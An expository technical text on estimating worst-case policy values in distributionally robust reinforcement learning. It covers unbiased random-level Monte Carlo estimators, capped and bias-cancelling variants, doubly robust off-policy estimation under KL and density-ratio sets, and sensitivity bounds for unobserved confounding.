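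1. Draw a level $N$ from 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probabilities $p_n=g(1-g)^n$. This is the number of tails before the first head when a coin lands heads with probability $g$.
2. Observe $2^{N+1}$ new trials.
3. Compute the plug-in worst-case value from all the trials, from the odd-numbered ones and from the even-numbered ones. Let $\Delta_N$ be the full-sample value minus the average of the two half-sample values.
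4. Divide $\Delta_N$ by the probability of the level, and add the reward $R_1$ from the first trial:

$$Z=R_1+\frac{\Delta_N}{p_N}.$$

With $g=5/8$, the level is 0 in 62.5% of runs, and in those runs the analyst sees two trials. Suppose the first succeeds and the second fails. The plug-in value from both is 0.280, and the single-trial values are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so $\Delta_0=0.280-0.5=-0.220$. Dividing by 0.625 gives $-0.352$, and adding the first trial's value of 1 gives an estimate of 0.648. If the failure had come first, the estimate would have been $-0.352$, which is not a possible value for this policy. If both trials have the same result, the correction is zero and the estimate is 1 or 0.

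When the candidate set is a ball around an estimated model, the correction is never positive. The full sample is an even mixture of its two halves, and the worst-case value is convex in the estimated model, so the full sample's worst-case value is at most the average of the two halves' values.

### Why the average is exact

Let $v_n$ be the average plug-in estimate from $n$ trials. At level $n$ the full sample has $2^{n+1}$ trials and each half has $2^n$, so $E[\Delta_n]=v_{2^{n+1}}-v_{2^n}$. The level occurs with probability $p_n$ and its correction is divided by $p_n$, so the probabilities cancel:

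$$E[Z]=v_1+\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}p_n\,\frac{E[\Delta_n]}{p_n}=v_1+(v_2-v_1)+(v_4-v_2)+(v_8-v_4)+\dots$$

Each term replaces the previous average with the next one. In the example, the running total goes 0.8, 0.730, 0.677, 0.638, 0.617 and so on. It converges to the limit of $v_n$, which is the worst-case value because the plug-in estimator is consistent. The sum starts at the correct value because the plug-in estimate from one trial is the reward of that trial.

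The impossibility result for fixed sample sizes doesn't apply because this sum has no last term. Each $v_n$ is a polynomial in the success probability $p$, such as $v_2=p^2+0.56\,p(1-p)$, but an infinite sum of polynomials can match the KL curve exactly. If the analyst caps the sample size, the sum stops early and a bias returns.

### Which values of g work

The expected number of trials is

$$E[2^{N+1}]=2g\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\bigl(2(1-g)\bigr)^n=\frac{2g}{2g-1},$$

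provided $g$ is above 1/2. Otherwise large samples are too common and the sum is infinite. The variance of $Z$ is finite if

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{E[\Delta_n^2]}{p_n}$$

is finite, and here large samples must not be too rare, because a rare level has a small $p_n$ and so a heavily magnified correction. If $E[\Delta_n^2]$ shrinks like $4^{-n}$, the terms behave like $\bigl(4(1-g)\bigr)^{-n}$, and the sum is finite when $g$ is below 3/4.

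The rate $4^{-n}$ comes from using both halves. Write $a$ and $b$ for the success rates in the two halves, so that the full sample has success rate $(a+b)/2$. If the worst-case value $V$ is a smooth function of the success rate, its linear part cancels in $\Delta_n$, and what remains is about

$$-\tfrac18\,V''(p)\,(a-b)^2 .$$

The two rates differ by an amount of order $2^{-n/2}$, so $\Delta_n$ is of order $2^{-n}$ and its square is of order $4^{-n}$. If the analyst had subtracted the estimate from only one half of the sample, the linear part would not have cancelled, and the squared difference would be of order $2^{-n}$. The variance would then be finite only for $g$ below 1/2, and no value of $g$ would make both the variance and the expected sample size finite.

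The same thing happens at a kink. For the density-ratio set with $L=2$ and a true success probability of 2/3, the linear parts on the two sides of the kink differ, so they do not cancel. The estimate is still unbiased, but either its variance or its expected sample size is infinite.

Blanchet, Glynn and Pei (2019), in *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo*, treat the cases in between, where the squared difference shrinks like $2^{-(1+\alpha)n}$ for some positive $\alpha$. Then $g$ must lie between $1/2$ and $1-2^{-(1+\alpha)}$. They recommend $g=1-2^{-(1+\alpha/2)}$, which minimises an upper bound on the product of the variance and the expected amount of computation. For a smooth target, $\alpha$ is 1, which gives $g \approx 0.646$.

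### Ten samples per update

Robust Q-learning keeps a table with a value for every state and action. Each update moves every entry part of the way toward a new estimate of the robust Bellman operator. If each estimate uses new draws and is right on average, the errors cancel over many updates. A biased estimate would pull the table toward the wrong values however long the algorithm ran. The resulting estimate of the long-run value is consistent, but it can still be biased after any finite number of updates.

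Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced the random-level estimate to robust Q-learning with $g$ below 1/2, which made the expected number of samples per update infinite. At $g=0.4$, for example, about one draw of the level in a hundred requires 1,024 samples or more, compared with about one in 7,000 at $g=5/8$.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, moved $g$ to between 1/2 and 3/4. Their KL sets cover both the reward and the next state, so each update uses two independent random levels and an average of $4g/(2g-1)$ samples for each state and action. They chose $g=5/8$, which gives an average of five reward samples and five next-state samples. Their bound on the total number of samples is lowest at $g\approx 0.646$, but using 5/8 raises it by only about 3%.

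The proof assumes a simulator that can draw from any state and action. It also assumes a small radius $\delta$, with $1-e^{-\delta}\le p_{\min}/2$, where $p_{\min}$ is again the smallest positive probability of any reward or next state. The 0.8 policy just meets this condition at radius 0.1, since its limit is 0.105. For a policy that succeeds 99% of the time the limit is 0.005. With rewards of at most 1, $S$ states, $A$ actions and discount factor $\gamma$, the expected number of samples needed for a root mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ in the worst table entry is at most of order

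$$\frac{SA}{\delta^4\,p_{\min}^6\,(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This is the cost of learning the best robust policy. To evaluate a given policy instead, one averages the next state's value over that policy's actions rather than taking the best action.

The bound is very loose in places. At $\delta=0.1$ and $p_{\min}=0.2$, the factors in $\delta$ and $p_{\min}$ alone multiply to about 160 million. The factor $\delta^{-4}$ grows without limit as the set shrinks, even though the algorithm then turns into ordinary Q-learning. Wang and his co-authors believe this factor could be removed. In a four-state problem designed to be hard for Q-learning, the error grew with the horizon at a rate that suggests $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ rather than $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$.

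They compared the two ranges of $g$ on a stock-control problem that Liu and his co-authors had used. A shop holds up to seven items, and daily demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 7. Placing an order costs 3, storing an item costs 1 and each lost sale costs 2. Over 300 runs, the new version had a lower average error for any given number of samples. The older version's error curve had long flat stretches, where a single update used a huge sample without reducing the error much. The radius in this experiment was 0.5, while the proof allows only about 0.065 when the smallest probability is 1/8. The method therefore seems to work even when the proof's assumptions don't hold, as they conjecture, though this is one small problem.

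### Capping the sample size

Another way to keep the expected sample size finite is to set a maximum level $M$. In *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024), Wang, Zou and Wang set the correction to zero and draw a single observation whenever the random level exceeds $M$. The telescoping sum then stops at $v_{2^{M+1}}$, so the capped estimate has the same bias as a plug-in estimate from $2^{M+1}$ trials.

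Randomizing the sample size gives the low bias of a large sample with far fewer observations on average. With $g=1/2$, a level that needs $2^{n+1}$ observations occurs with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, so each level adds one observation to the expected total, which is $M+2$. With $M=9$, the estimate for the 0.8 policy uses 11 trials on average and has the same bias as a plug-in estimate from 1,024 trials, about 0.00014. A plug-in estimate from 11 trials is too high by about 0.02.

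Raising the cap $M$ reduces the bias but can increase the variance. Wang, Zou and Wang prove that the variance grows at most in proportion to $M$, apart from logarithmic factors, and that the bias is at most of order $M2^{-M/2}$. The bias bound holds even if the target has kinks, and for a smooth target the bias falls like $2^{-M}$. Because the cap keeps the variance and the expected number of samples finite even at a kink, their results cover total variation and chi-squared sets as well as KL, with no limit on the radius. For KL, the dependence on the smallest probability improves from $p_{\min}^{-6}$ to $p_{\min}^{-2}$. If that probability is 0.01, the factor falls from $10^{12}$ to $10^4$.

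### Long-run average reward

Discounting gives little weight to the distant future, which makes it unsuitable for a queue or a warehouse that will run for years. The alternative is the average reward per step over an unlimited time. Suppose an active customer earns the firm 1 a month and stays active with probability 0.8, while a lapsed customer returns with probability 0.5. In the long run a customer is active $0.5/(0.5+0.2)\approx71\%$ of the time, so the average reward is 0.71. If each transition distribution can vary within a total variation radius of 0.1, the probabilities of staying and returning are 0.7 and 0.4 in the worst case, and the average reward falls to $0.4/(0.4+0.3)\approx0.57$.

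Without a discount factor, the robust Bellman operator no longer shrinks the largest difference between two guesses of the state values. Xu and colleagues prove that it does shrink the span of their difference, which is the highest entry minus the lowest. The proof assumes that, under every candidate model, the policy can get from any state to any other and the process doesn't run in a fixed cycle. Shrinking the span is enough because adding the same constant to every state's value makes no difference to an average-reward problem.

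Their method, a robust form of temporal-difference learning, evaluates a given policy in two stages. It first learns each state's value relative to a reference state, using capped random-level estimates with $g=1/2$. It then holds those values fixed and estimates the average reward from the residual of the Bellman equation. For contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets, the number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the usual rate for estimating a simple average.

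The bias from the cap does not average out over the updates, and the error bound multiplies it by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. The cap must therefore rise as the target error falls. Raising it by two levels halves the bias bound and adds only two samples to the expected number of samples. The weak point is a factor $1/(1-\kappa)^2$ in the number of samples, where $\kappa$ is the rate at which the operator shrinks the span. This rate is not known in advance and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

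Contamination sets need none of this machinery. Their worst-case expectation is linear in the nominal model, so a single observed next state $s'$ gives the unbiased estimate

$$(1-\delta)\,v(s')+\delta\min_s v(s).$$

The lowest value is simply the smallest entry in the current table, so no further sampling is needed to find it.

### Cancelling more of the bias with fixed sizes

Roch, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, accept some bias and use no random level. For a smooth function of an average, the bias of the plug-in estimate from $n$ observations has the form $c_1/n+c_2/n^2+\dots$. They compute plug-in estimates from $n, 2n, 4n, \dots, 2^Kn$ observations and combine them with weights that add up to one and cancel the first $K$ terms of the bias. For $K=1$ the weights are $-1$ and $2$. For $K=2$ they are $1/3$,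 $-2$ and $8/3$, and the remaining bias is of order $1/n^3$.

They use this estimator to learn a policy with the highest worst-case average reward under KL and chi-squared sets. The number of samples grows only slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon^2$. Earlier multi-level methods also need $1/\varepsilon^2$ if we count the expected number of samples, as Xu and colleagues do. This paper gives $1/\varepsilon^3$ for those methods because it counts the largest sample a capped method could draw. The higher-order estimator's real advantage is that it uses a fixed number of samples for every estimate. The unknown factor $\kappa$ is also absent from this paper's bound, but for a different reason. The algorithm updates the table by Halpern iteration, which averages each newly computed table with the starting one and doesn't need the operator to shrink the distance between tables.

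Cancelling the bias also adds noise here. Each smaller sample is the first part of the largest one, so with $K=2$ the weights on the first $n$ observations cancel to leading order and they contribute almost nothing. The variance is about four times that of a plug-in estimate from the same $4n$ observations.

The KL formula poses a further difficulty because it maximises over a multiplier. Roch and colleagues correct the bias at each multiplier on a grid and then take the highest result. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each one is unbiased. Their stated bias bound has one term for the grid spacing and one for the bias left at each multiplier, but none for this effect. For the 0.8 policy, choosing the multiplier on the same sample accounts for about an eighth of the plug-in estimate's bias.

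### Estimates outside the possible range

With $g=5/8$, about one in six estimates for the 0.8 policy is negative, like the $-0.352$ in the example. Replacing the negative estimates with zero would raise the average from 0.605 to about 0.68, a bias about as large as that of a plug-in estimate from four trials.

Any estimate that is unbiased for every success probability must sometimes be negative, whatever the rule for when to stop sampling. Suppose such an estimate were never negative. For a policy that succeeds with probability 0.05, the KL worst case is 0, so the estimate would have to be 0 on every record the policy could produce. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.8 can produce exactly the same records, so its estimate would also always be 0, even though its worst case is above 0.

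Jacob and Thiery prove a more general result for observations that can take any real value. No algorithm that works for every distribution with a finite mean can turn such observations into nonnegative unbiased estimates of a nonconstant function of their mean. Their proof replaces a tiny share of the observations with an enormous value, which shifts the mean by a fixed amount. The algorithm almost never receives a replaced observation, so to lower its average output it would have to return very large negative numbers when it does.

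Averaging many estimates brings the result back into range, but slowly, because both the estimates and the number of trials they require have heavy tails. For every $g$ below 3/4, the number of trials has infinite variance. At $g=5/8$, the estimate has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, so the sample variance, and any confidence interval built on it, converges slowly. Lowering $g$ to 0.6 makes the fourth moment finite and raises the expected number of trials only from five to six.

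Out-of-range values can do more damage when an algorithm feeds its estimates back into further calculations. Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo*, study an operator that, like the KL formula, takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials. They use either a plug-in estimate or the unbiased Blanchet–Glynn estimate in repeated Bellman updates. In theory, the unbiased version needs much less computation at high accuracy, because the amount grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$, while the plug-in version's grows faster than any power. In their control problems, however, the unbiased version could become numerically unstable as the number of updates rose, while the plug-in version stayed stable even with small samples. A likely reason is that a very negative value, once exponentiated, dominates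 the next average.

### Mean squared error at equal cost

For a single evaluation from one pool of data, the plug-in estimate is usually more accurate. With 10,000 trials of the 0.8 policy, its standard deviation is 0.005 and its bias is negligible. The same number of trials yields about 2,000 random-level estimates at $g=5/8$. Each has a variance of 0.33, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.013 and about six times the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate.

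The ranking changes when the analyst has to process the data in small batches and average the results. The average of a thousand plug-in estimates, each from ten trials, was too high by 0.024. The random-level average has a typical error of 0.013, so it is about twice as accurate. With batches of ten, the unbiased method has the lower mean squared error once the total exceeds a little over 2,000 trials. With batches of a hundred, the total must reach about 700,000 trials. Q-learning is an extreme case of small batches, because each update uses only a few new observations and there may be millions of updates.

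Parallel computing also splits the work into batches. *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2024) compares methods that reach the same mean squared error. The standard biased version of multi-level Monte Carlo fixes the highest level and the number of samples at each level in advance. For a smooth target, the paper's rates imply that cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the total computation, and the wait for the slowest processor, roughly as follows.

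| Method | Total computation | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels, one processor | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed levels, equal work on many processors | 1,000 | 10 |
| Random level, many processors | 100 | 22 |
| Random level with a cap, many processors | 100 | 10 |

Removing the bias therefore saves no computation compared with the standard method, but it gives a result sooner if enough processors are available. The uncapped version takes longer to finish than the capped one because some processor is likely to draw a very high level, so on this comparison it is better to accept the small bias that the cap introduces.

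An analyst can also remove only the part of the bias that more samples would not reduce. Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, evaluate policies, such as an investment rule, that depend on an unknown parameter. Their KL set is centered on the prior distribution of that parameter. For each parameter value drawn from the prior, they estimate the policy's value from a few simulated histories and put the result into the exponential of the KL formula. The bias from using only a few histories would remain however many parameter values they drew, so they remove it with a random level. The logarithm outside the average adds another bias, which they leave uncorrected because it vanishes as the number of parameter values grows. The final estimate is therefore biased in finite samples, with an error of order $1/\sqrt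 n$ for $n$ parameter values.

All the random-level methods need new observations on demand. A simulator can supply them for any state and action, but a hospital's records can't supply another thousand patients when the random level comes out as 9. Resampling the existing records doesn't remove the bias, because the records then take the place of the nominal model. If the log holds 100 trials with 85 successes, random-level estimates from resampled trials average to the worst-case value around a success rate of 0.85, which is the plug-in estimate from the log. The original bias remains, and resampling adds noise.

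## How well can the worst case be estimated from data logged under another policy?

A worst-case value estimated from a fixed log is usually biased, but the bias can be negligible. The estimate's error can shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ records, even if the analyst has to learn the logging policy's action probabilities from the same log. If hidden factors influenced both the actions and the outcomes, the analyst has to assume a limit on their influence.

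### Weights that add up to one

The KL formula depends on the nominal model only through $W(a)=E[e^{-R/a}]$, where $a$ is the multiplier. Blanchet and colleagues estimate this average from the logged rewards $r_i$ and their importance weights $w_i$:

$$\hat W(a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-r_i/a}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

They then maximise $-a\log\hat W(a)-a\delta$ over $a$. Their central limit theorem assumes that they know the logging policy, and that no action and no reward is too rare. The error, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, then converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

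$$\frac{a^2}{W(a)^2}\;E\!\left[\frac{\bigl(e^{-R/a}-W(a)\bigr)^2}{\mu}\right],$$

where $a$ is the best multiplier and $\mu$ is the probability that the logging policy takes the evaluated policy's action. In the coin-toss log, with a success rate of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1, this variance is about 0.52. With 100 rounds the estimate therefore has a standard deviation of 0.072, compared with 0.051 for 100 direct trials.

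Dividing by the sum of the weights matters far more here than in ordinary evaluation. Suppose the analyst divides by $n$ instead, and let $S$ be the average weight in the log. The estimate of $W(a)$ is then $S\,\hat W(a)$, and the expression to maximise becomes

$$-a\log\hat W(a)-a(\delta+\log S).$$

Skipping the division therefore changes the radius from $\delta$ to $\delta+\log S$. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and the success rate among the rounds with action A is about 0.8. If A comes up in 48 of 100 rounds, $S$ is 0.96, the radius shrinks to 0.059, and the estimate is 0.65. If A comes up in 52, the radius grows to 0.139 and the estimate is 0.57. If A comes up 45 times or fewer, the radius is negative, the expression grows without limit as $a$ increases, and the estimate is infinite. Infinite estimates occur in 18% of logs with 100 rounds and in about 0.1% of logs with 1,000. Kallus and colleagues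 found such estimates when the weights were small, and proved that they occur exactly when $\delta<-\log S$.

The weight must also stay outside the exponential. Blanchet and colleagues criticise an estimator that multiplies each reward by its weight and then applies the KL formula to the products. In the coin-toss log, the products are 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so that estimator converges to 0.383 instead of 0.605.

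### When the action probabilities are unknown

Hospitals and firms often don't record the probabilities with which they chose their actions. An analyst can estimate these probabilities with a flexible machine-learning method, but the estimates may converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and their error then carries over to the self-normalised estimate. Even when the probabilities are known, the self-normalised estimate has a higher variance than necessary.

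In ordinary evaluation, a doubly robust estimator addresses both weaknesses by adding a regression that predicts the reward. The KL formula instead requires a prediction of $e^{-R/a}$, which depends on the multiplier $a$, whose best value isn't known in advance. Fitting a regression for every possible multiplier would take a lot of computation, so Kallus and colleagues fit two regressions at a single initial guess of the multiplier.

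Write $W_0(a)=E[e^{-R/a}]$ and $W_1(a)=E[R\,e^{-R/a}]$. The slope of the KL formula is zero at the best multiplier, so the multiplier and the worst-case value $V$ satisfy

$$-\log W_0(a)-\frac{W_1(a)}{a\,W_0(a)}-\delta=0,\qquad V=-a\log W_0(a)-a\delta .$$

Together with the definitions of $W_0$ and $W_1$, these are four equations for four unknowns. The method solves them as follows.

1. Split the log into several parts. Set one part aside and estimate the action probabilities from the rest.
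2. Divide the rest into two halves, and use one half to get an initial guess of $a$, for example with the self-normalised estimator.
3. On the other half, fit regressions that predict $e^{-R/a}$ and $R\,e^{-R/a}$ at the initial guess from the situation and the action.
4. For each record in the part set aside, and for $j=0$ and $1$, compute
$$\hat f_j(x_i)+\hat w_i\,\bigl(r_i^{\,j}e^{-r_i/a}-\hat f_j(x_i)\bigr).$$
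5. Repeat this for every part, average over all records to estimate $W_0(a)$ and $W_1(a)$, and solve the equations above.

In step 4, $\hat w_i$ is the estimated importance weight and $\hat f_j(x_i)$ is the prediction for the action that the policy would take in situation $x_i$. (If the policy randomises, the first term averages the predictions over its actions, and the second uses the prediction for the logged action.)

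The action probabilities and the regressions are nuisance functions, which the analyst has to estimate on the way to the target. Errors in them largely cancel. Suppose the logging policy takes the evaluated policy's action with probability $\mu$, which the analyst estimates as $\hat\mu$, and the regression predicts $\hat f$ where the true average is $f$. The expression in step 4 then averages to $\hat f+(\mu/\hat\mu)(f-\hat f)$, and its error is

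$$\frac{(\hat f-f)(\hat\mu-\mu)}{\hat\mu}.$$

The error is a product of the errors in the two estimates, so it vanishes if either estimate is right and is small if both are nearly right. In the coin-toss log, $W_0$ is 0.506 at the best multiplier. If the regression predicts 0.556 and the analyst takes the coin's probability to be 0.55, the combined estimate is off by 0.0045, compared with 0.05 for the regression alone and 0.046 for unnormalised weighting alone. An error of 0.05 in $W_0$ shifts the worst-case value by about 0.1, while one of 0.0045 shifts it by about 0.01.

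Statisticians call this insensitivity to small nuisance errors Neyman orthogonality. It is also why a rough initial guess of the multiplier is good enough. A wrong guess makes the regressions slightly wrong, but that error is also multiplied by the error in the action probabilities.

The calculation treats $\hat f$ and $\hat\mu$ as fixed, so each part of the log has to be set aside in turn while they are fitted on the rest, a procedure called cross-fitting. If a regression had memorised a record's reward, it would leave no residual for the second term to correct. Cross-fitting avoids this problem and still uses every record. Kallus and colleagues note that two parts are enough for the theory, and suggest five in practice.

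### How accurate the nuisance estimates have to be

Let $e_\mu$, $e_f$ and $e_a$ be the errors in the action probabilities, the regressions and the initial multiplier. Kallus and colleagues require the product $e_\mu(e_f+e_a)$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This holds if, for example, each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ records, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so these three estimates can be much less accurate than the final result.

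A nuisance estimate that converges quickly can compensate, within limits, for one that converges slowly. If the initial guess of the multiplier comes from the self-normalised estimator, its error is about as large as the error in the estimated action probabilities. Those estimates must then converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, however good the regressions are. Rerunning the whole method with the new multiplier as the initial guess relaxes this requirement.

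Under the product condition, the estimate is asymptotically normal and semiparametrically efficient. This means that no regular estimator has a lower variance in large samples, unless it assumes a particular form for the rewards or the action probabilities. (The word "regular" excludes estimators that do unusually well at one distribution and badly at others close to it.)

The gain over self-normalised weighting depends on how well the recorded situation predicts the reward. Suppose the policy succeeds with 90% of younger and 50% of older customers, and a quarter of customers are older. If the logging policy is a fair coin, the efficient variance is 0.47, which is 9% below the self-normalised estimator's 0.52. If the logging policy had chosen A one time in ten, the reduction would be 17%. The original coin-toss log records no situations, so there would be no reduction.

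Kallus and colleagues compared the two estimators in a simulation with five actions, radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 30 random seeds. The situation was a random point in a square, and both the logging policy and the evaluated policy randomised over the actions. In half the settings, the estimators used action probabilities estimated with gradient-boosted trees. With enough data, the doubly robust estimator had the lower mean squared error in every setting. From about 10,000 records on, it did about as well with estimated probabilities as the methods that used the true ones.

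In the simulation, the doubly robust estimator could be less stable than the self-normalised estimator when little data, unknown action probabilities and a large radius were combined. Removing any one of these difficulties restored its advantage. The doubly robust version used there also normalised its weights, which helped in small samples. The simulation doesn't test the theorem under the conditions it assumes, because the rewards were normally distributed and the theory requires them to lie between 0 and 1. For other f-divergences, the same construction works with two multipliers and three regressions.

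### Prices instead of a few actions

When a shop can charge any price in a range, a log of past sales almost never contains the exact price that a new policy would charge, so nearly every record has an importance weight of zero. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, also give weight to records with nearby prices, using a bandwidth $h$ to set how near a price must be.

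This smoothing adds a bias because customers respond differently to different prices. A single customer's payment drops to zero once the price exceeds what the product is worth to them, but the average payment changes smoothly if valuations vary smoothly between customers. The bias is then of order $h$, or $h^2$ under a stronger smoothness condition. A smaller bandwidth $h$ lowers the bias but leaves fewer usable records. The random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nh}$, so 10,000 records with $h=0.1$ are roughly as informative as 1,000 records at the right price.

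The product condition is weaker than before. If $h$ shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$, the product of the nuisance errors only has to shrink like $n^{-2/5}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. The final estimate also converges more slowly, however, so the advantage is smaller than it sounds. The simulation results were much like those with five actions. Over 20 seeds, the doubly robust estimator beat smoothed importance weighting when data were plentiful, but could be less stable with fewer than 1,000 records.

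### Policies that act over many steps

Bennett and colleagues estimate a policy's worst-case long-run value from logged transitions, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. Their density-ratio set, with bound $L$, constrains the next-state probabilities. A simple average over the log wouldn't estimate the worst-case value even if the evaluated policy had generated the log, because the policy reaches different states under the worst-case model than under the nominal model.

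The estimator needs three nuisance functions:

- The worst-case action value $q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, in the worst-case model.
- The threshold $\beta(s,a)$ separates the next states that the adversary makes more likely from those it makes less likely. It is the quantile of the next state's value at level $1/(L+1)$.
- The visitation ratio $w(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes $a$ in $s$ in the worst-case model, divided by the share of such records in the log.

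Bennett and colleagues learn $q$ and $\beta$ by starting from a value of zero everywhere, then repeatedly estimating the quantile of the next state's value and fitting a regression to the one-step worst-case target. They choose $w$ so that the policy enters each state as often as the worst-case transition probabilities imply.

Let $\hat v(s')$ be the average of $\hat q$ over the policy's actions in the next state, and $\hat V$ the value of the starting state according to $\hat q$. The estimate averages the following expression over the log, again with cross-fitting:

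$$\hat V+\hat w(s,a)\,\bigl[r+\gamma\,\hat\rho(s')-\hat q(s,a)\bigr],$$

$$\hat\rho(s')=\frac1L\,\hat v(s')+\Bigl(1-\frac1L\Bigr)\Bigl[\hat\beta+(L+1)\min\bigl(0,\hat v(s')-\hat\beta\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The average of $\hat\rho$ is the density-ratio formula with the conditional value at risk (CVaR) written out. The square bracket in the first line measures how far $\hat q$ is from satisfying the worst-case Bellman equation, and the visitation ratio converts these one-step errors into an error in the long-run value.

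In the subscriber example, a customer pays 1 a month, stays with probability 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9. With $L=2$, the lowest chance of staying is 0.6 and the worst-case value is $1/(1-0.54)\approx2.17$. Suppose the analyst's first estimate is 2.5. The Bellman error is $1+0.54\times2.5-2.5=-0.15$. The visitation ratio is 2.17, because the expected discounted number of payments is 2.17 and every record in the log is for a current subscriber. The corrected estimate is $2.5-2.17\times0.15\approx2.17$, which matches the worst-case value exactly. If the analyst had estimated the visitation ratio as 2.0, the corrected estimate would have been 2.20, still much closer to the worst-case value than 2.5.

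For this estimator, the error is at most of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}+e_w e_q+e_q^2+e_\beta^2 ,$$

where $e_w$, $e_q$ and $e_\beta$ are the errors in the three nuisance functions, and the squared terms use the largest error over all states and actions. The action values appear in a squared term of their own because they also determine which next states fall below the threshold. A perfect visitation ratio therefore doesn't remove their error completely. If $q$ and $\beta$ converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the visitation ratio converges, and the product $e_we_q$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the estimate is asymptotically normal and efficient.

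### Valid bounds and sharp bounds

A valid lower bound never exceeds the true worst-case value, and a sharp one equals it. An error in the threshold makes the bound less sharp but leaves it valid, because the CVaR is a maximum over thresholds and a wrong threshold can only lower the result. If the analyst of the subscriber log sets the threshold at half the value of a subscriber rather than all of it, and gets everything else right, the estimate falls from 2.17 to 1.75. With a threshold of zero, it falls to 1.32.

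Other errors can put the estimate above the worst-case value, as happened with the uncorrected estimate of 2.5. Bennett and colleagues identify two settings in which their estimator remains valid even though some nuisance estimates converge to the wrong function.

The method was tested on a simulated control problem with a one-dimensional state and two actions, using ten logs of 20,000 transitions each. The table gives the mean squared error for estimates from the action values alone, the visitation ratio alone, and the combined estimator.

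| $L$ | Action values only | Visitation ratio only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000240 | 0.002722 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.004053 | 0.003584 | 0.003244 |
| 4 | 0.009799 | 0.013862 | 0.008721 |
| 8 | 0.006247 | 0.052643 | 0.005713 |

The combined estimator always had the lowest error. At $L=1$, where the set contains only the nominal model, its error was about one-fiftieth that of the action values. For the larger sets, its error was only 9% to 20% lower, and at $L=4$ and $L=8$ that difference is well within the variation between logs. Bennett and colleagues report that the estimates were valid throughout, which suggests that most of the remaining error was a downward bias of the kind that wrong thresholds produce. An efficient estimator removes this bias only in large samples, and 20,000 transitions were apparently too few.

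### Hidden factors as a candidate set

In the earlier example of sturdy and frail patients, the estimate from the log was 0.8 for treating everyone, but the true value was 0.6. The candidate set for this problem needs a limit on how strongly the hidden trait could influence the doctors.

A common way to state the limit is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a bound on a ratio. The odds of treatment for a patient with a given hidden trait, divided by the odds for all patients with the same record, must lie between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma\ge1$ is the sensitivity parameter. At $\Gamma=1$ the hidden trait has no influence on treatment. In the example, doctors treated five sixths of the sturdy patients,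 so the odds of treatment were 5 to 1 for the sturdy, 1 to 5 for the frail and 1 to 1 for all patients. The ratios are therefore 5 and 1/5, so $\Gamma$ is 5.

The limit on the doctors' choices implies that, if the untreated patients had received the treatment, each outcome would have been between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ times as likely as among treated patients with the same record. This is the same density-ratio set, applied only to the untreated patients, whose outcomes under treatment nobody observed. Half the patients received treatment and 80% of those treated recovered, which gives the following bounds.

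| $\Gamma$ | Lowest success rate for the untreated half, if treated | Lowest value of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

At the correct $\Gamma$ of 5, the bound is 0.48, well below the true value of 0.60. The bound is still sharp, because a different hidden trait with no more influence on the doctors could have produced the same log with a true value of 0.48. With no limit on the hidden trait's influence, the bound is 0.40, since the recoveries among the treated half are on record. The analyst can compute an upper bound in the same way, and at $\Gamma=2$ it is 0.85. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until new data resolve the confounding.

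Baitairian and colleagues extend such bounds to survival times, where some patients leave a study before the outcome is known. Their estimator combines treatment probabilities, an outcome regression and a quantile. In large samples, the bounds are sharp if the quantile and at least one of the other two estimates are correct, and they remain valid if the quantile is wrong. On simulated and real data, the bounds were tighter than those of an earlier method and took less time to compute. However, the guarantee holds only if the estimates of how likely patients are to leave are accurate and leaving doesn't depend on the hidden factor, so it would fail if frail patients dropped out more often than their records suggest.

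A bound can also be loose because the analyst has summarised the data too much. Park, Lu and Yang (2026) show this in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, which concerns trials where people may ignore their assignment. They want to estimate the average outcome among compliers, the people who take a treatment only if offered it. Those who take it when offered include both compliers and people who would have taken it anyway. The analyst can work out the share of compliers in this group from the data, but not who they are.

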